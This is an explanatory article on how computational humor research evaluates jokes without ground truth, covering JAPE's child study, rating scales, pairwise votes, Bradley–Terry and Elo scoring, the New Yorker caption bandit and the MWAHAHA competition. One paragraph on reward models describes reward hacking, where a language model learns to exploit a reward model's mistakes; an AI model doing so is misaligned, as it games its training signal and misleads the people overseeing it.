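# What Computational Humor Research Teaches About Evaluating Outputs Without Ground Truth

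## Why funniness has no ground truth

Computational humor is the study of jokes with computer programs. Linguists and computer scientists have tried to build joke-writing software since the early 1990s, as Amin and Burghardt recount in *A Survey on Approaches to Computational Humor Generation* (2020). From the start, they have had to score its output without ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on the evaluator. Developers of AI systems face a similar difficulty when they want a model to give better advice or propose better research, and the humor literature contains three decades of attempts to deal with it.

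### Recognizing, rating and generating jokes

A humor recognition program decides whether a text is a joke. For example, "What kind of animal plays cricket? A bat" is a joke, while "What kind of yellow fruit can you eat? A banana" has the same form but isn't one. Both come from test materials described in *Evaluating humorous properties of texts* (Ritchie, Munro and colleagues, 2008). *Dutch Humor Detection by Generating Negative Examples* (2020) reports that most recognition systems give a yes-or-no answer. To make the task harder, the researchers in that study built their non-jokes from words in the joke collection, so that a program could not succeed by spotting words typical of jokes. Recognition has an answer key of sorts, because the researchers know which texts they took from a collection of jokes.

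Rating is the task of predicting how funny people will find a text. *Jokes Aside* (De Ponte, 2026) gives two examples from the forum Reddit, where users vote on jokes. "Why is leather armor best for sneaking? It's literally made of hide" scored 1,486, while "What do you call a beaten-up pretzel? A salted pretzel" scored 5. A rating program has to predict that gap from the words alone, and its predictions can be checked only against how users happened to vote.

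Generation means producing new jokes. In 2013 Saša Petrović and David Matthews wrote a program that fills in the sentence "I like my X like I like my Y, Z", and one of its results was "I like my relationship like I like my source, open." A new joke has no votes yet, so somebody has to judge it.

### Incongruity and its resolution

Most theory-based systems draw on the idea that a joke sets up one interpretation and then forces the reader to switch to another. In one riddle from De Ponte's data, a debater who is stabbed during an argument says "good point". The reader first takes the phrase as a debating compliment, notices that this is an odd response to a stabbing, and then sees that "point" can also mean the tip of the knife. The clash is the incongruity, and the second reading resolves it. The linguist Graeme Ritchie broke this down into five properties: the first reading is more obvious,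 the punchline conflicts with it, the punchline fits the second reading, the two readings contrast, and the second is in some way odd or taboo. Other theories trace laughter to a feeling of superiority or to the release of tension. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) explains that programmers have mostly passed over these other theories because they describe the experience of humor but offer little guidance on how to construct a text.

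A text can meet these conditions and still fall flat, because they cover only the structure of the words and not whether the reader has heard the joke before, saw the second meaning coming or cares about the subject. De Ponte tested how well structure alone predicts ratings. He used 521 jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z", which website visitors had rated from 1 to 5. From numerical representations of word meaning, he measured how well Z fits X, how well it fits Y, how far apart the two readings are, and how evenly balanced the two fits are. The best program trained on these measures put 57.1% of jokes in the right rating class. Thomas Winters and colleagues had reached 61.5% in 2019 with cruder word-frequency counts. De Ponte's regression to predict the average rating did slightly worse than guessing the overall mean every time.

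Two more collections of puns gave no better results. The pretzel riddle, which scored 5, balances its two meanings almost perfectly, while the leather armor riddle is less balanced. De Ponte noticed that the best-rated jokes cluster near perfect balance, and he suggests that balance may be necessary for a good pun but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is much weaker than the evidence that it is not sufficient, because only 14 of his 263 Reddit jokes fall in the top two score classes, and so few could cluster by chance. He also notes that his measures may not capture what he intended, since some of the jokes use no wordplay and others depend on knowing who a celebrity is. The result therefore counts more clearly against this way of measuring incongruity than against the theory.

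### JAPE and the children

The best-known early joke generator also produced text that had the structure of a joke but did not always have the effect of one. Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie built JAPE, short for Joke Analysis and Production Engine (*A symbolic description of punning riddles and its computer implementation*), at the University of Edinburgh in the 1990s. The program uses a dictionary that contains nothing specific to humor. A schema specifies how the key words must be related, for instance that one word has two meanings, and a template turns the chosen words into a question and answer. One result was "What's green and bounces? A spring cabbage!" Every riddle JAPE produces therefore has the structure of a punning riddle. In *An implemented model of punning riddles*, Binsted and Ritchie reported that the output was recognizably jokes, but that some were "not very good jokes".

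To test the program properly, the researchers turned to 120 children aged 8 to 11, an age group that enjoys punning riddles more than others do and is better at recognizing them. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the test used 200 texts: 80 riddles from JAPE, 60 from published joke books, 30 sensible questions with true answers, and 30 nonsense pairs made of random words. Each child read and heard 20 of them and said whether each was a joke, how funny it was on a five-point scale, and whether it was familiar. Nobody told the children that a computer had written any of the texts.

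As the project had hoped, JAPE's riddles as a group were rated more humorous than the non-jokes. Years later, Ritchie and colleagues used the same data to check whether the judges agreed with one another, which no earlier study of computer-generated humor had done, and found that they hardly did. The children called JAPE's riddles jokes 56% of the time and the joke-book riddles 61% of the time, but they also called the plain factual questions jokes 48% of the time. They leaned one way more strongly than coin-flipping would plausibly produce on only 15% of the texts, and chance alone would give about 5%. They agreed no better on how funny the texts were. Of the 200 texts, 192 got the lowest possible rating from at least one child, and 195 got a 4 or a 5 from at least one.

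Young children may be erratic judges, so the same paper reports a second study, with 80 undergraduates and short stories in place of riddles. Each of 16 stories came with four alternative endings, one of which made it a joke. In one of the jokes, a man rescues a girl who has fallen off a ship, turns down her father's reward and asks only who pushed him in. The students agreed very well on which texts were jokes. They called the stories jokes 96% of the time with the joke endings, and between 13% and 22% of the time with the other three kinds. They split on how funny the 16 jokes were. Only one joke got a clear majority in either direction. Of the rest, five leaned towards funny, eight towards unfunny, and two tied.

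The undergraduate study is small, and its authors call both studies preliminary. Still, it suggests that adults can agree fairly consistently on whether a text is a joke, even when they don't agree on whether it is funny. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that a joke program should be judged by its average over many texts, without trying to certify any single one.

### Evaluation practice by 2020

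Amin and Burghardt later reviewed twelve joke generators and found no standard method for assessing them. Most of the developers had asked people to rate jokes on a short numerical scale, as the JAPE team had. Few explained how they picked the jokes that the raters saw. Petrović and Matthews did, and said they chose their program's best jokes by hand. Scores for hand-picked jokes are a poor measure of what a program usually produces, so one proposal was to draw jokes at random and measure the share that people find funny. Another was to call a joke successful if people cannot tell it from a human-written one, whether or not it is funny.

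Funniness ratings are also hard to compare between experiments. De Ponte recounts that raters found 16.3% of Petrović and Matthews's computer-made jokes funny, against 33% of human jokes on the same template. When Winters and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a five-point scale instead of a three-point one, the figures were 11.4% and 27.4%. The lower figure for human jokes is not clear evidence that the jokes were worse. Without an external standard, only the comparison within each experiment means much.

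Amin and Burghardt also complain that everyone scored jokes one at a time. A program that prints endless variants of a single decent joke would do well on such a test but bore anyone who used it. They therefore ranked the twelve systems on variety as well as humorousness, and none came top on both. Programs with fixed templates made recognizable jokes of limited variety. The two neural networks in the sample wrote varied text that was not funny at all, such as "There is a square of the family." The evidence for these rankings is weak because Amin and Burghardt had only the three to five examples that each team had published, probably its best. They also defined humorousness as being identifiable as a joke, which is the question the undergraduates agreed on, so their humorousness ranking does not measure how funny the jokes are.

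Humor researchers are not unusual in this. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) reviews 23 papers from 2020 on programs that write poems, stories, puns and similar texts. Most did not explain why they chose the qualities they asked people to rate. One team evaluated its generated Finnish poems in two ways and got contradictory results. Versions in standard Finnish scored higher than dialect versions on every quality when readers rated the poems on a scale, but when readers saw the two versions side by side, they more often picked the dialect one as original, creative and poem-like.

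Without ground truth, a claim of success in humor is hard to settle, as a recent anecdote shows. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that it and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly (Huamani, 2026). *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his interview with *New York Magazine*, in which he recalled a workplace chat channel with a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, that had been trained on humor. Colleagues told him, "Yeah, we solved humor," and he answered that they clearly had not. This is the recollection of one critic of the company, and his colleagues may remember the exchange differently. In his account, nobody mentions a test. "Solved" could have meant that the model beat professional comedians in a blind vote, or that people in the channel laughed,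 and Coxon could have rejected either one as the wrong standard.

### A proof, a research proposal and a joke

Two people who disagree about whether a mathematical proof is valid can settle the question by checking its steps, or by running a proof-checking program if the proof is in a formal language, but people who disagree about a joke have no such procedure. Loakman and colleagues point out that computer code and arithmetic can also be checked, and that work on reasoning in language models relies heavily on such tasks. Among the tests that accompanied the 2025 releases of Kimi K2 and Grok 4, they count nine on science, mathematics, coding or structured reasoning and one that touches on communication.

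A research proposal also has a correct answer, or a good part of it does. The experiment will work or it will not. But the reviewer has to decide before anyone has run it, and perhaps without the expertise to see a flaw. If one reviewer says that the method will work and another says that it won't, one of them is wrong and neither can yet show which. (How much the question is worth asking is a matter of values, and in that respect a proposal is closer to a joke.)

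A joke's quality consists in its audience's response. If one listener laughs and another does not, neither is wrong, and no later discovery will settle the disagreement. Funniness therefore has no ground truth, but a researcher can still measure it as the share of a given audience that laughed. Someone has to choose that audience first, and nothing in the joke determines the choice.

Adding raters from the same audience gives a better estimate of how that audience responds to a joke, which is what we want to measure. If the reviewers of a proposal all share a blind spot, though, adding more of them makes their average more precise but doesn't correct the error.

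### Reward models and scalable oversight

AI developers often train language models on human judgments, usually with the help of a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer. First, a language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people say which they like better (a pairwise comparison). The developers then train the reward model on many thousands of these choices, adjusting it until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. After that, the reward model can score new answers in place of people, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, the language model may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

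These steps are the same whether or not a correct answer exists. If raters compare research proposals, the reward model learns which proposals look convincing to them, and those may not be the ones that would succeed. If they compare jokes, it learns their taste. Loakman and colleagues recommend this kind of training to fit jokes to particular audiences.

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. A reviewer might have a second AI system search a proposal for flaws, or split a long piece of work into parts small enough to check. These methods all assume that the work has merits or faults that a person with better help would see. Such help is less useful for judging a joke. An explanation can supply a reference that a listener missed, but a listener who still does not laugh has not overlooked anything.

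## Collecting human judgments and turning them into a ranking

To measure how an audience responds to jokes, researchers can ask raters to say whether a joke is funny, give it a number, pick the best and worst of a small group, or choose the funnier of two. The question determines what researchers can calculate from the answers and how many answers they need.

### Labels and scales

A yes/no label asks the rater to accept or reject one text. The share of people who answer yes is easy to interpret, but it is the same for a joke that everyone finds mildly amusing and one that everyone finds hilarious. Potash, Romanov and Rumshisky (2017), in *#HashtagWars*, objected to yes/no labels for this reason. They ran a competition to predict which tweets a television comedy show would rank funniest, and scored programs on whether they picked the funnier of two tweets. The competition was part of SemEval,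 an annual series in which research teams run programs on a shared language task. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020), a later competition on news headlines edited to be funny, used graded ratings so that programs could learn to predict how funny a headline was.

A yes can also be ambiguous, since it may mean that the text is a joke or that the rater laughed at it. The undergraduates in Ritchie and colleagues' study agreed about whether a text was a joke but not about whether it was funny. The organizers of HAHA, a competition on humor in Spanish tweets, separated these judgments by letting voters mark a tweet as not humorous, or mark it as humorous and rate it from one star (not funny) to five (excellent).

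Numerical scales let raters express degree. They also require fewer judgments, because each joke needs only its own ratings. But one person's 3 may be another person's 4, and a rater who has just read ten bad jokes may be generous to the eleventh. Ratings can also bunch together. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that on the three-point scale readers of *The New Yorker* use for cartoon captions, the average caption scores 1.21, and even the ten best in each contest average only 1.82. Nearly all the differences between captions therefore fall in the lower half of the scale, below 2 ("somewhat funny").

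Scoring instructions can also make ratings harder to interpret. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), raters first decided whether a caption was relevant to its cartoon. They had to give irrelevant captions a 1, the same score used for relevant captions that weren't funny. A low average could therefore come from either kind of caption.

The average also depends on who is on the panel. *How to Evaluate Humorous Response Generation, Seriously?* (2018) had almost 300 people, some volunteers and some paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, rate 30 dialogue jokes from different sources. The raters' age, gender and language proficiency partly explained why ratings varied, as did the jokes' topics. The finding about topics is less secure, since 30 jokes leave only a few for each topic.

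### Choosing between jokes

In best–worst scaling, the rater sees a small group of jokes, often four, and picks the funniest and the least funny instead of giving each joke a number. If the rater picks A as the best of jokes A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B and C unranked against each other. To score a joke, a researcher can count how often raters picked it as best, subtract how often they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared.

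Raters don't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but they must keep four jokes in mind and pick a winner even if all four are terrible. The simple count also ignores how good the other jokes in each group were. A mediocre joke that appears in weak groups will outscore a good one in strong groups, unless the researcher shows each joke in many different groups.

Pairwise comparison reduces the group to two. Each decision is simple, but 100 jokes form 4,950 pairs, and people often disagree about a pair. In *Humor in Collective Discourse*, Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015) tested automatic methods of finding the funniest caption among thousands of entries to the *New Yorker* contest. Seven Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 15,154 pairs of captions, and could answer that one was funnier, both were funny or neither was. One caption led by at least four votes in 36.9% of the pairs. Seven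 coin tosses would produce such a lead 12.5% of the time, so the workers clearly shared some preferences. Still, for most pairs, seven people were not enough to produce a clear winner.

A pairwise result also measures a caption only relative to its opponents, so an unfunny caption can come out nearly even against weak ones. As a control, Radev and colleagues included captions from two websites devoted to unfunny captions. On average these lost by only 0.09 votes per pair, while the contest's official winners won by 1.78. The unfunny captions did so well because a poor automatic method had selected many of their opponents.

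Options such as "both are funny" and "neither is funny" recover some of the missing information if researchers use those answers. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) released 2,543 comparisons of computer-generated one-liners from their website Humor Arena, where visitors could also answer that both jokes were good or both were bad. They discarded these answers when training a model to predict which joke people prefer, so the model could learn which of two jokes people would choose, but not whether either was good.

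Many researchers now favor comparisons over rating scales. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that models which compare two jokes predict people's choices better than models which score each joke separately, but they didn't test whether people judge more consistently when comparing or when scoring. The two formats can also give opposite results, as they did for the Finnish poems that Hämäläinen and Alnajjar reported on.

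### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo ratings

A list of wins and losses is not yet a ranking, because some jokes may have faced stronger opponents than others. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every joke a positive number, its strength. If joke A has strength a and joke B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

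A joke of strength 2 should beat a joke of strength 1 in two votes out of three. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The comparisons need not cover every pair. Suppose A beats B in two-thirds of their votes, and B beats C in two-thirds of theirs. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 match both results, and they imply that A would beat C in four votes out of five, even if nobody has compared A with C.

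This prediction assumes that funniness can be measured on a single scale, which may not hold when an audience is divided. Suppose a third of the audience ranks three jokes, from most to least funny, as pun, satire, slapstick. Another third ranks them satire, slapstick, pun, and the rest rank them slapstick, pun, satire. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet the audience prefers the pun to the satire, the satire to the slapstick, and the slapstick to the pun, each by two to one. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three jokes the same strength, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

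Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, put the same relationship on a more convenient scale. If d is A's rating minus B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When two systems have equal Elo ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 100 points raises that chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a system's Bradley-Terry strength, plus an arbitrary constant. Because the constant is arbitrary, only differences within a leaderboard are meaningful, and a rating of 1,050 on one leaderboard may represent better jokes than 1,100 on another.

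In chess, ratings change after every game. The player's new rating is the old one plus K × (result − predicted result), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and K controls the size of the steps. If K is 32 and two equally rated players meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Updating after each game suits players who improve or decline over the years. But with a fixed set of jokes, the final ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrived. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once and reporting the strengths on the Elo scale.

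Zhang and colleagues note that developers of reward models typically make the Bradley–Terry assumption too. Under this assumption, the difference between a model's scores for two texts determines the probability that people prefer one to the other.

### Gaussian processes for sparse comparisons

A plain Bradley–Terry fit treats each joke's funniness as a separate unknown, so when a joke appears in only a few comparisons, one eccentric vote can move it far up or down the ranking. In 2019, Edwin Simpson and colleagues addressed this problem with Gaussian process preference learning. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a few observations by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs. Here the input is a numerical description of a text, and the output is its funniness. When a joke wins a comparison, its estimated funniness rises, and the estimates for similar jokes rise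 a little with it. The method also estimates uncertainty, which remains large for a joke unlike any that people have compared.

Simpson and colleagues had 28,210 comparisons of 4,030 texts, so each text appeared in 14 comparisons on average. When data were sparse, their method ranked the texts better than best–worst counts did. Its weak point is the assumption that similar texts are about equally funny. Zhang and colleagues note that a minor change of wording can drastically alter how funny a caption is. Today's reward models also share information between similar texts, but they do so with large neural networks.

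### How many votes a small difference needs

If joke-writing system A has an Elo rating 30 points above system B's, A should win about 54.3% of the votes between them, because 1/(1 + 10^(−30/400)) ≈ 0.543. An experiment has to distinguish 54.3% from 50% to detect this lead.

The uncertainty in an observed win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. For rates near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 0.98/√n on either side, where n is the number of votes. An interval around 54.3% excludes 50% only if 0.98/√n is below 0.043, which takes about 520 votes.

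Even then, the experiment could easily miss the difference. If A's true win rate is 54.3%, the sample win rate will fall below that about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,060 votes. Bigger differences require far fewer. With a lead of 100 points, about 50 votes are enough for an interval around the expected win rate to exclude 50%.

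A lead of 30 Elo points is small. Zhang and colleagues showed paid workers a cartoon with two captions, one from the top ten in the crowd's ranking and one from around rank 1,000. Individual workers picked the top-ten caption 60.8% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 76 points. That is a modest lead for a caption ranked nearly 1,000 places higher, and 30 points is less than half of it.

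These calculations assume that votes are independent, which they often are not. The comparisons in Humor Arena came from 391 sessions, with an average of about 6.5 comparisons per session, and one visitor's votes all reflect the same taste. Even a thousand votes on a single pair of jokes would reveal little about the two systems that wrote them. Comparing systems requires votes from many people on many prompts.

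A tournament can save votes by using indirect evidence. With 25 systems there are 300 pairs, so collecting 520 votes per pair would take 156,000 votes. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the votes are spread evenly, about 1,000 votes per system are enough to estimate each difference just as precisely. Since each vote involves two systems, that is roughly 12,500 votes in total.

### How the *New Yorker* contest spends its votes

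The *New Yorker* Cartoon Caption Contest is the largest source of crowd judgments in this field. Every week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers suggest more than 6,000 captions on average. Editorial staff remove captions that are not humorous, are offensive or contain personal information. Visitors to a website then rate the rest as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3), and the editors use these ratings to make their final choice. Zhang and colleagues released a dataset of 365 contests, with more than 2.2 million captions and about 284 million ratings. Contests drew 778,586 ratings on average, although one drew only 31,173.

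If the website spread the ratings evenly, each caption would get about 129. But most captions are not very funny, and the editors need to find the best few. Showing visitors one dull caption after another might also drive them away. The website therefore uses a bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing unfamiliar slot machines has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he has hardly tried. The algorithm treats captions as the machines and ratings as the payouts.

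The basic version, the upper confidence bound algorithm, works as follows:

1. For each caption, it stores the number of ratings so far, n, and their average.
2. It calculates a priority for each caption: the average plus √(2 ln(4n²) / n). The added term is an allowance for uncertainty, which is large when n is small and shrinks as ratings accumulate.
3. It shows a visitor the caption with the highest priority.
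4. It adds the visitor's rating to that caption's record, recalculates n and the average, and returns to step 2.

The formula needs at least one rating, so each caption has to get a first one before the competition between them begins.

Suppose caption A averages 1.5 after 100 ratings. Its allowance is 0.46, so its priority is 1.96. Caption B averages 1.2 after 25 ratings, but its allowance is 0.79, so its priority is 1.99 and the next visitor sees B. If that visitor and the next one both find B unfunny, its average falls to 1.19, its allowance to 0.77 and its priority to 1.95. The algorithm then shows A again, and B won't get many more ratings unless the other captions' priorities fall too.

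The real website has to handle many visitors at once, so it sends captions in batches and updates the records as often as it can. Some contests used KL-UCB, a variant designed for ratings that can take only a few values. The dataset lists which algorithm each contest used.

As a result, captions in the top 5% receive 821 ratings on average, while those in the bottom half receive around 85. The top 5% therefore get about as many ratings in total as the bottom half.

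This helps the editors but leaves the weaker captions poorly measured. If 85% of raters find a caption unfunny, 10% somewhat funny and 5% funny, its true average is 1.20. After 85 ratings, the 95% interval extends about 0.11 on either side, and after 821 ratings it would extend less than 0.04. Since the average over all captions is only 1.21, many of the weaker ones must lie close together, and much of their order is probably noise.

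A good caption can also keep a low average if the first few visitors happen to dislike it, because the algorithm then shows it less often and collects fewer ratings that could correct the error. If a bad caption gets high ratings early, the algorithm shows it more often, and the additional ratings soon bring its average down. The averages of rarely shown captions are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

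A bandit by design concentrates votes on exceptional captions, and anyone who reuses the ratings for another purpose has to allow for this. When Zhang and colleagues built pairs of captions to train a reward model, they kept only pairs whose average ratings were at least three standard deviations apart. The rule removes many doubtful pairs, but also the close calls on which a model would need the most help. Random sampling works better than a bandit for estimating how funny a joke program's typical output is.

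### MWAHAHA

Task 1 of SemEval-2026 was a joke-writing competition called MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate). *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first shared task on general-purpose humor generation. It attracted 309 registered users, and 37 teams submitted systems for the final evaluation. The systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese in one part of the competition and captions for animated GIFs in the other.

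A competition like this could easily reward systems for repeating memorized jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov, who competed as team lmfaoooo, cite an experiment by Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25. To make old jokes harder to reuse, the MWAHAHA organizers required each text joke either to include two given words that rarely occur together or to relate to a given news headline. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) reports that teams received only these inputs and no labeled jokes to train on. A system could still fit the required words into a familiar template, but it couldn't simply submit a popular joke unchanged.

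The organizers scored the systems through arena voting, a format borrowed from a website where visitors compare chatbots. Voters saw two texts that different systems had produced from the same input and picked the funnier one. Anyone on the internet could vote, but entrants could not vote in the final round, which ran from February 3 to 21 (Chiruzzo, 2026, *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*). The organizers also hired raters through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies.

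According to the MWAHAHA results page, the organizers turned votes into ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model and putting the results on an Elo-like scale. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the ratings many times. The range containing the middle 95% of a system's recalculated ratings is its 95% interval. Some systems received more votes than others because the website picked pairs at random and voters could skip them.

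Turning these intervals into ranks had odd effects, which are visible in the trial round of late 2025. In *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), the organizers explain that a system's rank is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, meaning that their whole interval lies above its own. These are five of the 25 systems in the English trial:

| System | Rating | 95% interval | Rank |
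|---|---|---|---|
| insa_abbas | 1282 | 1228–1356 | 1 |
| baseline | 1096 | 1054–1154 | 2 |
| lmfaoooo | 1081 | 1051–1122 | 2 |
| begumyivli | 1020 | 958–1068 | 2 |
| jjuliar | 1021 | 991–1050 | 4 |

Under this rule, a system can rank higher because its rating was measured less precisely. The last two systems, begumyivli and jjuliar, have almost the same rating, but jjuliar is two ranks lower because its interval is narrower. Its upper end, 1050, is just below the intervals of lmfaoooo and the baseline, while begumyivli's wider interval overlaps them.

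Systems that share a rank can also have very different ratings. In the Chinese trial, deepgpt was rated 1250 and junyao_chen 980, a 270-point gap which implies that deepgpt would win about 83% of the votes between them. Both ranked first because their very wide intervals overlapped by two points.

### A simple baseline in first place

For comparison, the organizers entered their own baseline, which in the final round was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, with simple prompts. Castro and colleagues report that it tied for first place in every subtask. Most of the elaborate systems did only marginally better, if at all, and their intervals overlapped with the baseline's. These systems included ones that generated many jokes and ranked them, adopted comic personas, or used reinforcement learning.

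For their MWAHAHA entry, Tikhonov and Ivanov had models from Anthropic and OpenAI brainstorm associations and write 50 candidate jokes for each prompt. They removed near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules, then picked a winner with a model trained on people's choices in Humor Arena. They had hoped to adjust that model to MWAHAHA's voters but could not get the trial votes in a usable form. They placed first in English with a final rating of 1041 (interval 1009 to 1064), first in Chinese with 1081 (1031 to 1127), and second in Spanish with 1091 (1053 to 1121).

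In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking*, Barzel (2026) asked the organizers where the team jct_sb had finished. Santiago Castro replied that it was first "along with 8 other systems (including the baseline)".

One explanation is that the top systems are about equally funny. They all relied on capable language models, and the extra steps may have added little that voters could notice. Another explanation is that some systems were better, but the vote was too small to show it.

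The widths of the intervals help decide between these explanations. If votes were independent and the Bradley–Terry model held, lmfaoooo's intervals would correspond to roughly 600 votes on its English jokes, 400 on its Spanish jokes and 200 on its Chinese jokes. Two systems with intervals as wide as its English one would need ratings about 55 points apart for those intervals not to overlap. The trial round's rule would detect a difference between two such systems only about one time in ten if one would truly win 54.3% of the votes against the other, and about four times in five if it would truly win 60%.

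The overlap rule is part of the problem because it is too strict. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find the difference significant. With intervals of this width, a direct test would need a gap of about 39 points. That is smaller than the gap the overlap rule requires, but the test would still usually miss a true lead of 30 points.

So the English result is good evidence that no typical entry was far ahead of the baseline, but only weak evidence that the entries were equal to it. Arena voting can reveal a large lead. In the English trial, insa_abbas was rated 186 points above the baseline, which implies it would win about 74% of the votes between them. That rating may be too high, because the organizers kept only each team's best-rated submission, and the highest of several noisy ratings tends to be an overestimate. No team called insa_abbas appears in Chiruzzo's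 list of final entries, so the final vote did not test whether its lead would last. The intervals for Chinese were wider, so even a fairly large advantage could have gone undetected.

The organizers could test whether the English leaders beat the baseline by collecting more votes on only the uncertain comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54.3% against the baseline, they would need about 1,060 independent votes for each challenger. If the nine-way tie Castro described was in English, testing the other eight systems would take about 8,500 votes. The *New Yorker* contest collects about ninety times as many ratings in an average week.

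## Disagreement between raters and whose taste counts

Collecting more ratings makes an average more precise, but it doesn't explain why people disagree. Suppose one rater gives a joke a 5 and another gives it a 1. The second rater may have clicked at random, may dislike that kind of joke, or may not have recognized the celebrity in the punchline. A researcher should throw out a random click but keep a 1 that reflects the rater's taste. If the rater didn't know the celebrity, the rating is useful only if the joke's intended audience wouldn't know the celebrity either.

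### Carelessness, taste and missing context

The most direct way to separate inconsistency from taste is to have the same people rate the same jokes twice, with enough time in between for them to forget their first answers. If one person gives a joke a 5 both times and another gives it a 1 both times, they have different tastes. If the same person gives it a 5 and then a 1, at least one of the ratings reflects something passing, such as a lapse of attention or a bad mood. (A joke may also be less funny the second time, so a drop across all raters doesn't mean that they were careless.)

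In *Broadening Humor* (2018), Ruch, Heintz and colleagues had 148 people answer a questionnaire about their own comic styles, such as irony and nonsense, twice, one to two weeks apart. Their answers were very consistent, with a median reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But people may describe their sense of humor consistently and still rate individual jokes erratically.

*Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* (Rosenbusch and Visser, 2023) cites a study of why funniness ratings vary. Differences between raters, some of whom are more generous than others, explained more of the variation than differences between jokes, and the match between rater and joke explained even more. If each person rates each joke only once, though, the variation attributed to this match includes careless answers as well as taste, and only repeated ratings can separate the two.

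Researchers can check whether raters lacked context by asking if they understood the joke, or by telling half of them about the reference beforehand and comparing the two groups' ratings. Context and taste can both affect a joke's ratings. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) gives this example: "Why would Trump change a lightbulb?" "He was told Obama installed it." Readers who don't know that Donald Trump reversed many of Barack Obama's policies will miss the point. Republicans who do know may still not enjoy seeing Trump mocked.

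### How to compute an agreement coefficient

An agreement coefficient measures how far raters agree beyond chance. One of the most common is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two raters label ten jokes as funny or not funny. They both say "not funny" to seven jokes and "funny" to one, and they split on two. Observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. Expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all 20 would differ. Since 4 answers are "funny" and 16 are "not funny", that probability is 2 × 4 × 16 / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.337. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.337 ≈ 0.41. The raters agree on 80% of the jokes, but they both say "not funny" so often that they would agree on 66% by chance. If they had both said "funny" to four jokes and "not funny" to four, the same 80% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.62.

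For numerical ratings, researchers usually replace the share of differing answers with the average squared difference. A disagreement between a 1 and a 5 then counts sixteen times as much as one between a 1 and a 2.

Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. In *HumorGen* (2026), all three evaluators agreed on 31.7% of 60 pairs of jokes, but three people tossing coins would all agree on 25%. An agreement coefficient can also mislead if it uses the wrong chance level. *HumorRank* (2026) recorded each vote as the name of the language model whose joke won, then calculated alpha across all pairs. If four models win equally often, two names drawn at random from the whole pool differ 75% of the time, but two raters tossing coins over the same pair of jokes differ only 50% of the time. The coin-tossing raters would therefore get an alpha of 0.33 instead of 0.

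### HaHackathon

HaHackathon, a 2021 SemEval competition, included a task on predicting which jokes divide people. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (*SemEval-2021 Task 7*, 2021) collected 10,000 English texts, 80% from Twitter and the rest from a collection of short jokes. Twenty Americans rated each text, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70. They first said whether the text was meant to be humorous. If so, they rated it from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it".

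To catch raters who ignored the instructions, the organizers checked how each rater had labeled texts from the joke collection, most of which had an obvious setup and punchline. They discarded 301 of 2,364 batches because the rater had called fewer than 60% of these texts humorous. No such check exists for the funniness ratings, because a rater who gives every joke a 1 may dislike them all.

Alpha was 0.736 for whether a text was humorous, 0.518 for how offensive it was and only 0.124 for how funny it was. An alpha of 0.124 means that disagreement between two ratings of the same joke was about 88% as large as disagreement between two ratings picked from the whole pool. Such low agreement isn't unusual for humor. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists an alpha of 0.16 for an earlier set of funniness ratings on 27,282 tweets.

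The average of many ratings can be reliable even when single ratings have a low alpha. If single ratings have reliability α, the average of k raters has reliability kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). For α = 0.124 and 20 raters, this comes to 0.74, so the averages from two such panels should correlate fairly strongly, even though the members of each panel disagree about nearly every joke.

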